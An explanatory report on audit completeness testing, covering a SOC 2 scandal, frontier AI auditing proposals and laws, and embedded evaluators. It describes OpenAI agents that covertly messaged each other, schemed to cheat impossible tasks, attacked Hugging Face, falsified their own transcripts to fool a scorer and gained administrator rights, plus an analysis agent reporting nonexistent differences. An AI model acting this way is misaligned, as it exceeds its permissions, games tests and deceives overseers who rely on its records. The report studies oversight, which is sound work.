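Delve denied the allegations. It wrote in its *Response to misleading claims* that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and that customers may choose their own auditor. It also argued that compliance frameworks are standardised by nature. IANS Research reported that Delve also said the supposed fake evidence consisted of standard templates.

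Standardisation explains why hundreds of companies might have the same list of controls, and perhaps the same tests, but not why they would have identical findings about whether customers had left. Delve's better defence would be that the leaked files were drafts, and that the auditors replaced the placeholder results with real ones. DeepDelver anticipated this and compared drafts with the reports that some customers had published. In the example the post describes in most detail, the only difference was a digital signature. A fair test of the defence would require comparing all the final reports with their drafts and examining the auditors' working papers, which the leak did not include.

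In early April the founders apologised to customers, and Kaushik wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. Delve was removing auditors who did not meet its standards from its network, offering customers free repeat audits, and halting any automation that interacted with audit workflows. It would also make clear that its templates for policies, board meetings and risk assessments were only starting points. The offer of repeat audits suggests that Delve was not confident in its customers' reports, though none of this is an admission of fraud, and automation of audit workflows could mean something as innocent as sending files to an auditor.

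The same statement called the posts a smear campaign built on fabricated claims and selected screenshots. Kaushik wrote that an attacker had bought the product under false pretences and copied Delve's audit-tracking spreadsheet, which later appeared in the post. If so, the spreadsheet is genuine, though the attacker may have broken the law to get it. How it leaked does not affect whether 259 reports share a sentence.

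The Tech reported on 9 April that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, had removed the company from its directory, which Kocalar called "parting ways". The Tech reported allegations and denials, but no finding by a court or regulator. A later legal commentary, Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, described the dispute as still unfolding.

A bad report from Delve did not necessarily mean that the customer had bad security. Scape, one of Delve's customers, wrote in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls existed independently of Delve and that the question was whether anyone had properly verified them. The PCAOB staff draw the same distinction about deficient audits.

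### What the AICPA told peer reviewers

Accountants were concerned about fast SOC 2 work before the Delve post. On 1 February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy published an article warning that promises of "fast and easy" reports threatened their credibility. In May, the AICPA issued an alert to peer reviewers, though the magazine's account of it does not mention Delve. Carl Mayes, an AICPA vice president, said that some firms rely too heavily on outside platforms without applying the judgment that the standards require.

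The alert directs reviewers to consider the firm's use of technology and its relationships with platform companies, whether its examination timelines are reasonable, and whether it adapts the work to each customer's risks. The timeline alone can reveal a problem. If a firm with ten staff issued 200 Type 2 reports in a quarter and each person worked 60 days, it had three staff-days for each report, including reading the system description and testing every control.

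Five is enough to find a template that the whole firm uses, but not always enough to find one used less often. A copy stands out only next to another copy, so the reviewer needs at least two among the five. If a fraction f of a large firm's reports come from one template and the reviewer picks five at random, the chance of getting at least two is

1 − (1 − f)^5 − 5f(1 − f)^4

If half the reports are copies, this is 81 percent, and it falls to 26 percent if a fifth are. Choosing different partners also has a drawback, because a partner who reuses one report for every customer contributes only one report to the comparison. A reviewer who suspects a particular partner would do better to compare two or three of that partner's reports.

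If the reviewer concludes that the examinations did not meet professional standards, the firm is more likely to receive a deficiency in its peer review report. It may then have to revise its quality management system or have an outsider review completed work. From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to identify upcoming reviews of firms that perform SOC 2 examinations, contact the review team leaders early and help them choose which reports to look at. The AICPA has also had experts check some reviewers' conclusions since the mid-2010s.

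These measures should make crude copying riskier, but they are much less effective against a platform that varies its wording, which current software can do easily. Five reports with different sentences, sample sizes and minor exceptions would pass a comparison even if nobody had tested anything. To catch that, a reviewer has to check the evidence for a single examination and ask where each item came from, when the auditor received it and who, if anyone, had already written the result by then.

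### One supplier for the evidence and the conclusion

A test is informative only if its result would have been different had the log been incomplete. In terms of odds, a reader who learns that a log passed should multiply the odds that it is complete by

P(pass | log complete) / P(pass | log incomplete)

Suppose a test, done honestly, passes every complete log and one in four incomplete logs. A complete log is then four times as likely to pass as an incomplete one, so a reader who thought the odds were even should now put them at 4 to 1, an 80 percent chance that the log is complete. If somebody writes the conclusion before the test, every log passes, complete or not, and the reader learns nothing about the log from the report.

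The same loss can happen without any dishonesty. Suppose a platform connects to only 40 of a company's 45 servers because nobody has linked the other five. The platform draws up the server inventory and collects the logs through the same connections. An auditor who compares the two will find 40 servers in each and conclude that the logs cover everything. The comparison looks like a completeness test, but it can't reveal the missing five because both lists leave them out. If the platform also drafts the sentence "no exceptions noted", nobody has had a reason to count the servers another way.

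An auditor who uses a platform can avoid this by getting at least one side of the comparison from a source the platform cannot write to, such as the cloud provider's bill. The auditor should also choose the test, and record its result only after seeing the evidence. The Delve drafts raise doubts about whether this happened.

Customers can't easily tell when this has not happened. A customer who received one of the 259 reports would have read that a small company had no incidents, no changes among its key staff and no departing customers for three months, which is believable. Mondaq's advice to be curious when dozens or hundreds of companies all report no incidents is sound, but few customers ever see dozens of reports from one auditor, while the firm that signs them does.

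## Who may examine frontier AI developers' records, 2025 to 2026

A service auditor must follow the accounting profession's rules for testing a company's information, but the outside reviewers of frontier AI developers (the companies that build the most capable models) have no such binding rules. Most of these reviewers are research organisations, and they see the records they have persuaded a developer to show them.

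As of December 2026, no American state law in force requires a frontier developer to have an independent audit. Illinois will be the first state to require one, in January 2028. Until then, a reviewer who wants a log of access to model weights has to ask the developer, which may refuse.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and co-authors, proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs). These are the most detailed attempt to match what reviewers see to what they may conclude. Some of the co-authors worked for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which now examine developers, so they had a professional interest in wider access.

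| Level | Records the reviewer gets, on top of those below | What the review can miss | Feasible | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Written representations, an organisation chart, a little non-public information about one system | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | Already | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Samples of training and testing logs, records of computing power, past incidents, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
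| AAL-3, high | Detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin, authority to examine any system | Collusion, or deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs across all the company's infrastructure, short-notice inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody foresaw | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

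The last two dates depended on large investments starting soon after January 2026. The paper also called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. It recommended AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

At AAL-1, reviewers take the company's statements largely at face value. They run their own tests of the model, so they can establish that it gives dangerous answers, but they can say little about who read its weights. AAL-2 reviewers rely mainly on evidence they gather directly. They can catch carelessness, basic security failures and test results that the company picked because they looked good, but they assume that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. A reviewer who makes these assumptions about an access log could accept it as complete even if a row were missing,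 such as the one for Kerr's read at 02:47.

AAL-3 reviewers can examine any system, monitor it continuously over several years, and be paid by someone other than the developer. AAL-4 assumes that a well-funded company is trying to cheat, and is meant for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China. Cryptographic proof of origin shows which machine wrote a record and whether anyone has altered it since, but like numbered rows, it protects only the reads that the machine recorded.

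The paper's summary of the levels does not mention logs of access to weights. An AAL-2 reviewer might never see one, though an AAL-3 reviewer could insist on it. But the paper gives two good reasons to ask for these logs. First, a developer may protect its public service well and its weight storage badly. At least two frontier companies have had AI research stolen. Second, a developer keeps many versions of its models and may place custom weights in a data centre that a customer controls, so a perfect log of one storage location would not cover those copies.

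### Looking for what a company left out

For the highest levels, Brundage and his co-authors want methods that can show whether a company has withheld or selectively disclosed information. The first is compute accounting, or tracking how a company uses its computing power. Suppose a developer owns 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. If it records 6.6 million of those hours as work and 300,000 as idle, the remaining 300,000 need an explanation, since they would be enough to run 1,000 chips for 12.5 days.

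This gives an auditor something like a ledger total, which an access log lacks. It works best for large training runs. Copying a file of weights takes almost no chip time, so a theft would not show up as missing hours.

The paper also recommends random sampling of logs and of lineage records, which show the data and earlier versions that a model came from. Lineage records can reveal rows missing from the log, which sampling the log alone can't do. If they show that engineers trained version 7 from version 6 in May, the log should contain a read of version 6 at about that time. The paper proposes comparing a company's public documents with its private ones as well. This would catch a developer that told the public that ten people could reach the weights while an internal policy listed thirty.

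The last two methods are protected channels for employees to report problems and cash bounties for those who do. Former employees exposed the Equity Funding fraud, which is good precedent for relying on insiders. A whistleblower may be the only way to learn of a read that left no record anywhere, though only if a colleague noticed it.

The paper recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, meaning they count the refusal against the company. It cites an international auditing standard and the PCAOB's AS 3105 as precedents, and calls for a fair process for settling disputes. The precedents are somewhat milder than the proposal, since a financial auditor who can't get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, and need not conclude that the missing evidence was unfavorable.

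If a developer withholds the June rows of a weight-access log, it may be enough for the reviewer to report that the claim about who read the weights has no support for June. This rightly leaves the burden of proof on the developer and doesn't accuse anybody of theft. A developer that hands over the June log with some rows missing is harder to deal with, because the reviewer has no refusal to draw an inference from.

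### What the laws require

The Illinois governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The bill's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each such developer to publish and follow a safety framework and to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance.

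The framework has to describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The Act does not define "unreleased", so a developer might argue that the word excludes a model that customers already use online, even though its weights are still secret.

The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. This should cover an access log if the framework relies on one. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. An auditor could still compare two exports of a log row by row in the developer's offices, but it would be harder to recheck the exports a month later or have a second auditor repeat the comparison.

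Illinois's audit provisions require audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but do not mention testing whether records are complete. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" normally means the AICPA's standards for auditing financial statements, which require auditors to consider whether a company's information is complete and accurate. An auditor who was not an accountant could reasonably argue that those standards don't fit a safety framework. It is therefore unclear whether auditors must test a log's completeness, and Illinois would do well to settle the question before 2028.

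Industry raised a version of this problem before the bill passed. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reported that a representative of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told a committee that private auditors would be making highly subjective judgements without national standards. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work. Both may be right, because accounting firms know how to test a list, but nobody has yet agreed what a frontier developer's controls should achieve. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

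The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail and describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed. The developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days. Readers could learn from that description whether the auditor tested the log, unless the developer redacts it. The text of the Act gives state officials a copy "with redactions", although National Law Review's summary says they receive the full report.

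Two other provisions have limited effect on access logs. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but unauthorised access to weights counts as one only if it results in death, bodily injury or another harm that the Act lists. A log showing that a stranger had copied the weights would not by itself trigger a report. The Act also forbids materially false statements about how a large developer follows its framework, but it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, which might well cover a developer that trusted an incomplete log.

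The earlier frontier laws, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, don't require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California has started to regulate auditors, though it doesn't yet require frontier developers to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026. SB 813 directs a state agency to set requirements for choosing and regulating independent organisations that assess AI risks, according to the legal alert *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

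AB 1405 may have limited immediate effect. An earlier version covered only audits required by state statute, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. If the final text does the same, it would not cover reviewers whom a frontier developer invites in. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, called the two laws a first step towards later audit requirements. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a body closer to the PCAOB that would inspect auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

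In the European Union, the AI Act lets the European Commission request documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Developers may also sign a voluntary code of practice, whose safety and security chapter asks them to control and monitor access to stored, unreleased weights. A company that follows the code should therefore have an access log. Whether the log is complete depends on how the company monitors access, and a regulator who requests it will have to check this just as any other reviewer would.

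### Reviewers inside the companies

Voluntary arrangements have moved faster than the laws. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match him with "employee-like access". Later that month, six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies pledged in the accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

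Anthropic announced its first embedded team, from METR, on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story. They did not get access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

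Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for reviewers. Those in the first tier have a narrow assignment and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Second-tier reviewers see more and need no approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, and the reviewers may criticise those redactions in public. METR is in the third tier, with employee-like access and similar rights to publish.

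A reviewer working inside the company can do more to check that records are complete. For its review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR had worked from internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, all of which the company controlled. A reviewer with an account on the internal systems can run a query themselves, which removes the risk that an engineer chose the wrong dates or edited the file. But METR could do this for an access log only if its accounts gave it access to the place where Anthropic stores such logs, and a risk-assessment team may have no reason to look there.

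The first results came on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

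That right is valuable because it lets readers know how much they are taking on trust. But a redaction hides evidence only from readers, after the reviewer has seen it. If a company doesn't show the reviewer a record, the reviewer has nothing to disclose. Most of the public argument about embedded evaluators has concerned redaction, but a row missing from a log is hidden from the reviewer too.

OpenAI's programme is narrower than Anthropic's arrangement with METR. On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and the other three test how models behave. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*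 describes a six-week project.

Apollo's access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says that OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, threaten security or expose intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to withhold anything merely because it was unfavourable. That promise is hard to check, since a reviewer who never sees a file can't tell why it was withheld.

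Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If other employees approach the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that interviews with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Someone testing a log could also check Slack messages against it. For example, a message saying "moving the weights to the new cluster tonight" should have a matching row in the log.

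Another term bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to Apollo's statement, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. An attestation resembles a written representation, which auditors treat as weak evidence, so the term is less damaging than it seems if an assessor can follow up what an employee said. For example, if an engineer mentioned that logging was off for a week, the assessor could ask for the record of changes to the settings and publish what it showed, provided that the agreed scope included that record. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

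Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, and Tomek Korbak both welcomed the programme but judged that it fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI had fired Korbak, who had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

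None of these arrangements reaches AAL-3 as *Frontier AI Auditing* defines it. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest, but AAL-3 gives reviewers the authority to examine any system, and METR cannot examine model architecture. Apollo's four months would be long enough for AAL-2, but Transluce's six weeks would not.

### The case for limiting access

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Outside reviewers only partly solve this problem, because their reports can give away secrets and they may work for several competing developers. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open.

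Security is a stronger argument, because every extra person with access adds an account that a thief might take over. Admitting six outsiders to check a developer's security therefore makes that security slightly harder to maintain. Attackers also target the reviewers. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It said it believed that they had reached no sensitive information.

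Brundage and his co-authors answer that other industries share sensitive records safely. In a merger, for example, advisers study the target company's secrets in a closed environment called a clean room. Auditors could work on the developer's premises or use its monitored devices, and several teams could each see only part of the records. Software exists that would let a reviewer test a model while keeping each side's secrets from the other, but Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried it only on small systems not in commercial use.

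These measures address the security argument better than the commercial one, because a reviewer who takes no files away still remembers how a company trains its models. The commercial argument is weak for access logs, however. A log would show an outsider which employees open which files, and perhaps the code name of an unreleased model, but almost nothing about how to build one. Because its contents would help an intruder, it makes sense to show the log only on the premises, but not to withhold it.

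Developers choose their reviewers, which raises a separate concern about independence. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Goodfire's independence is more open to question. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down, and he compares its assignment to contract work. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

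### Who has checked the claims about weights

Anthropic's 2025 account of how employees get permission to access the weights is the most specific claim discussed here, but it is the company's description of its own controls. Anthropic's SOC 2 auditor would have tested those controls only if management had included them in the audit's scope, and the embedded reviewers' announced assignments cover other areas.

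At Anthropic, METR has published an assessment of the pace of research, and SecureBio is examining biological and chemical risks. Faculty, which the consulting firm Accenture owns, is discussing work there on evaluations and on whether models behave as intended. At OpenAI, Apollo will look for models that try to subvert their own safeguards, METR will study a large training run and the monitoring of models, Transluce will review tests of model behaviour, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings. None of this work is meant to find out who has read the model weights.

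## Outside reviewers test records supplied by OpenAI, July to August 2026

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers tested whether the records that OpenAI had given them were complete, and published the results. The records were transcripts of what AI agents had done and messages the agents had left for one another. They did not come from a weight-access log, and the researchers did not ask who had read a model's weights. But OpenAI held the records and its staff chose which ones to hand over, so the researchers had the same problem as an auditor relying on a list supplied by the company being audited.

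### The incident and the records

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages. Many had impossible tasks, and they used this message board to look for ways to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

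Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July and started work at its offices that evening. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all.

The reviewers relied on transcripts and messages. Each transcript lists one agent's actions in order, along with the reasoning the model wrote as it went. The messages came from a copy of one area of the package store. OpenAI said it had made the copy on 20 July.

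That area held about 20 million entries. The reviewers worked with the 1.2 million that began with two letters the agents habitually put at the start of their messages. This filter could have missed some messages, so the reviewers and an OpenAI researcher also examined the other 18.8 million entries, which did not look like deliberate communication.

Counting entries would have been a poor way to check whether the messages were complete. Agents often split a file into hundreds or thousands of entries, so about 87 percent of the 1.2 million entries were pieces of fewer than 6,000 files. Together, the entries made up just over 70,000 messages and files. Losing 10,000 entries could have meant losing ten files or 10,000 messages.

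### Two searches for transcripts

OpenAI first gave the reviewers about 80 transcripts and a partial set of about 150,000 message entries. The reviewers asked for more, and during the same visit received about 200 further transcripts and the full 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how OpenAI had put the data together.

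On the second visit, OpenAI said it had found the 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the attack, including mentions of Hugging Face's web address, the vulnerabilities the agents had used, and the message board's address. A later search for the board's address found about four times as many transcripts. The first search should have found all of these if any one sign was enough, so it may have required several signs at once or covered only some of the transcripts.

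The later search selected every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. The reviewers had proposed a similar search. It produced 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells to the public. The two sets together contained about 1,300 different transcripts, so roughly 180 were in both and about 100 were only in the first.

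In auditing terms, both searches were queries, and their parameters determined what the reviewers could learn. Anyone can work out what the second search leaves out: agents from other tests, agents that used only other channels, and anything outside that week. A partial list of keywords would not have been enough to do the same for the first search.

OpenAI also set the period of the inquiry, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The end date has some outside support, because Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts are consistent with this. But OpenAI has also said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. The period is therefore much better suited to investigating the attack on Hugging Face than to investigating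 everything the agents did.

### Tracing messages to the agents that wrote them

To test whether the transcripts were complete, the reviewers drew messages at random from the message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. This was tracing, with the board as the source.

On the second visit, the reviewers sampled 100 messages, leaving out files. Fifteen of these concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the reviewers found the writer of only three of them among the 285 transcripts. When OpenAI searched more carefully, it found six. Because the sample was so small, six out of 15 is consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 16 to 68 percent. OpenAI then drew 2,000 messages, kept about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25 percent of them. Allowing for matches the search had missed, it estimated the share at roughly 30 percent.

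The first set of transcripts therefore held less than a third of the recorded activity in the attack. OpenAI reported its result on 12 August and invited the reviewers back to work on a fuller set. The reviewers then repeated the test with 100 new messages from 7 to 13 July.

| Test | Transcripts searched | Messages traced | Writer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers, second visit | About 285 | 15 about the attack | 3 |
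| OpenAI, same messages | About 285 | 15 about the attack | 6 |
| OpenAI, larger sample | About 285 | About 300 about the attack | About 25% |
| Reviewers, third visit | About 1,300 | 100 on any subject | 99 |

The reviewers traced 93 of the 100 messages in the last test to the exact action that had posted them. For six more, they found the agent, or an agent whose script had probably sent the message, but not the action. They could not find the writer of the remaining message.

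The reviewers could identify why most of the six were missing. Some transcripts ended while the agent was still running, in one case about two hours before it posted the message. Others lost a section when the system restarted the agent's working environment. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it was seeing messages it did not remember sending, and the reviewers took this as a sign that part of its history was missing.

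Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in the transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90 percent of that activity. An agent can be in the set while part of what it did is missing, much as a log can have a row for an event but leave one of its fields blank.

The sample supports the first figure a little less firmly than the wording suggests. With one miss in 100, the best estimate is that the agents in the set wrote 99 percent of the messages, but at 95 percent confidence their share could be as low as about 95.3 percent. By the same method, the seven messages without an identified action could mean that up to nearly 13 percent of the activity was lost.

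In a separate estimate, the reviewers first calculated that the agents had lost 7.5 percent of their running time to restarts after finding the board, then lowered the figure to 3 or 4 percent of the agents' activity. The lower estimate agrees with the tracing test, but OpenAI redacted the reasons for the change as commercially sensitive, so readers cannot check them.

### What the 100 messages could not show

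OpenAI supplied both the source messages and the recorded transcripts, but the two were at least partly separate. Agents wrote the messages, a different mechanism recorded the transcripts, and the reviewers had a copy of a whole area of the store instead of a selection by keyword. This separation allowed the test to expose the gap in the first set. However, the reviewers could not sample messages missing from OpenAI's copy, so the test could not show whether the copy was complete.

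Some agents also communicated through a different part of the same package store, where one board was active about five hours before the main one began. OpenAI estimated that the copied area held at least 95 percent of the unauthorised communication that went through the store. The reviewers found this consistent with what they had seen but did not investigate it carefully. If the estimate is right, the store held up to about 3,700 other messages and files outside the copied area. Some agents also shared files outside the store, though the reviewers' scans suggested that this was a small minority of the communication.

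An agent that used only those other channels could be missing from both the messages and the transcripts, and the two records would still agree. The test also could not find a missing agent that read the board without posting, because there would be no message to trace. The sample excluded files, so the test provides no direct evidence about who posted them.

A more independent record of the attack was probably available from Hugging Face, whose servers received the agents' requests. OpenAI could not have left requests out of that record, so a reviewer could have tested the transcripts by taking a sample of requests from it and looking for each one in the transcripts. Financial auditors do a similar check when they write to a company's customers to confirm its records.

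A further weakness was that AI agents did most of the searching. The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so the reviewers gave the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. One agent missed a large amount of data when drawing a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Greenblatt jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a reprinted New York Times article.

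The reviewers checked samples of the agents' work by hand but acknowledged that they often had to defer to it. In the tracing test, a missed match makes the transcripts look less complete than they are, as happened with the first 15 messages, and a false match makes them look more complete. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, making up about 5 percent of the agents involved. The reviewers noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one.

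### Missing times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but not the time of each action, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the action times in the time available. Without them, the reviewers could not put 1,200 agents' actions in order. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by checking the date on its computer, and estimated the times of the actions in between.

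The reviewers then tested their time estimates by hiding a known time and predicting it from the other known times. Across about 139,000 trials, half the predictions were within about 12 seconds of the known time and 99.8 percent were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. These results probably overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to be close together and the estimates are least reliable where known times are scarce. The reviewers also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, and their estimates agreed to within a few minutes. This was a sensible test of accuracy, although it relied on the company's own answers.

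### Records that the agents had altered

The reviewers found that the agents had deliberately falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the set. The agents wrongly believed that the test's scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and they were practising ways to mislead it. All the alterations the reviewers found were small experiments and easy to spot.

The true number is probably higher than 96, because the scan that found those cases missed several others that the reviewers knew about. An earlier scan for deception had not detected the falsified entries at all. The reviewers looked for subtler or larger alterations and found none, but a successful alteration might be undetectable. Tracing a message to the right agent's transcript does not solve this problem, because other entries in that transcript can still be false.

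This is a harder version of the problem auditors have with administrators, because the agents could interfere with their own record while the system was writing it. Some agents also edited log files they could reach. Those edits did not affect the transcripts the reviewers read, because OpenAI recorded them separately. METR argued in October that developers should treat the tools that record what AI systems do as security-critical infrastructure.

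OpenAI stated that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the reviewers saw no sign that it had. This statement is similar to a written representation in an audit. The tracing test gives it some support, because the test would probably have detected the removal of many whole transcripts, but it could have missed a few careful cuts within long ones.

The reviewers also could not rule out later tampering. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that ran the package store, so they could have changed or deleted messages. The reviewers had no transcripts from that period. They thought it unlikely that anyone had materially altered the messages, because every attempt they saw in the earlier transcripts had failed and the agents had little reason to try. That judgement is reasonable,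 but the failed attempts happened before the agents gained those rights, so they are poor evidence about what happened afterwards. A copy made on 13 July would have removed most of the doubt.

### Whose investigation it was

OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether the work was independent. OpenAI announced it as an independent investigation, while OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* described a third-party assessment that had informed the company's own analysis. According to the Indian Express article, OpenAI "dictated the terms", limited the inquiry mostly to one week, and let the researchers study the logs only in its offices. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the newspaper that the inquiry had covered a small part of events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He considered the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems more important.

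Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) made a similar complaint in November, when OpenAI announced its embedded assessors. It pointed to the six days on site and the reliance on AI analysis as reasons to doubt that the July inquiry was a complete study. Both the New York Times and the parent organisation of Mother Jones have sued OpenAI over copyright, so readers have some reason for caution. But on the main facts, the critics largely repeat what the reviewers had already disclosed.

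Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI set the dates and that the two sides agreed to exclude other matters, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well it had investigated. The reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said it had also closed that model to its own researchers. The samples of records and the interviews resemble AAL-2 on the AAL scale, but AAL-2 assumes months of work.

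The agreement let the reviewers publish the scope and terms of their work, and let OpenAI redact any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited them to 30 in the published version, so they paraphrased the others. They worked with OpenAI on how to describe the redactions, and stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions the report noted.

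These terms were somewhat better than those METR had accepted before. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), which assessed OpenAI's safety tests on a model it was about to release, disclosed a nondisclosure agreement under which OpenAI had to approve the text. But the terms of the 2026 inquiry fell well short of what METR had asked for. Shortly before the inquiry began, METR had proposed that outside experts examining serious incidents be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

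The reviewers took no payment apart from the credits. They wrote that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies and that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They said these concerns had influenced their judgement calls on drafting and redaction, but that they stood by their substantive conclusions. They also praised OpenAI for sharing more than it had first planned to. OpenAI told the newspaper that the collaboration set an important precedent.

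The completeness test is good evidence that the terms did not suppress every awkward finding, since OpenAI's own replication confirmed that its first selection was inadequate and the company then supplied a better one. But OpenAI decided whether to supply more data. On 3 August the reviewers had sent it a list of the broader data they would need for more assurance, and OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data because assembling the rest would take a long time. If it had not changed its mind nine days later, the published findings would have rested on transcripts that contained less than a third of the messages about the attack.

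## Applying the tests to a log of access to model weights

Auditing standards do not mention model weights, so the programme below applies the rules for financial audits and SOC examinations to a log of access to them. It is a proposal, not a description of current practice, and it assumes that the developer cooperates and that the reviewer can work on the developer's premises for a few months.

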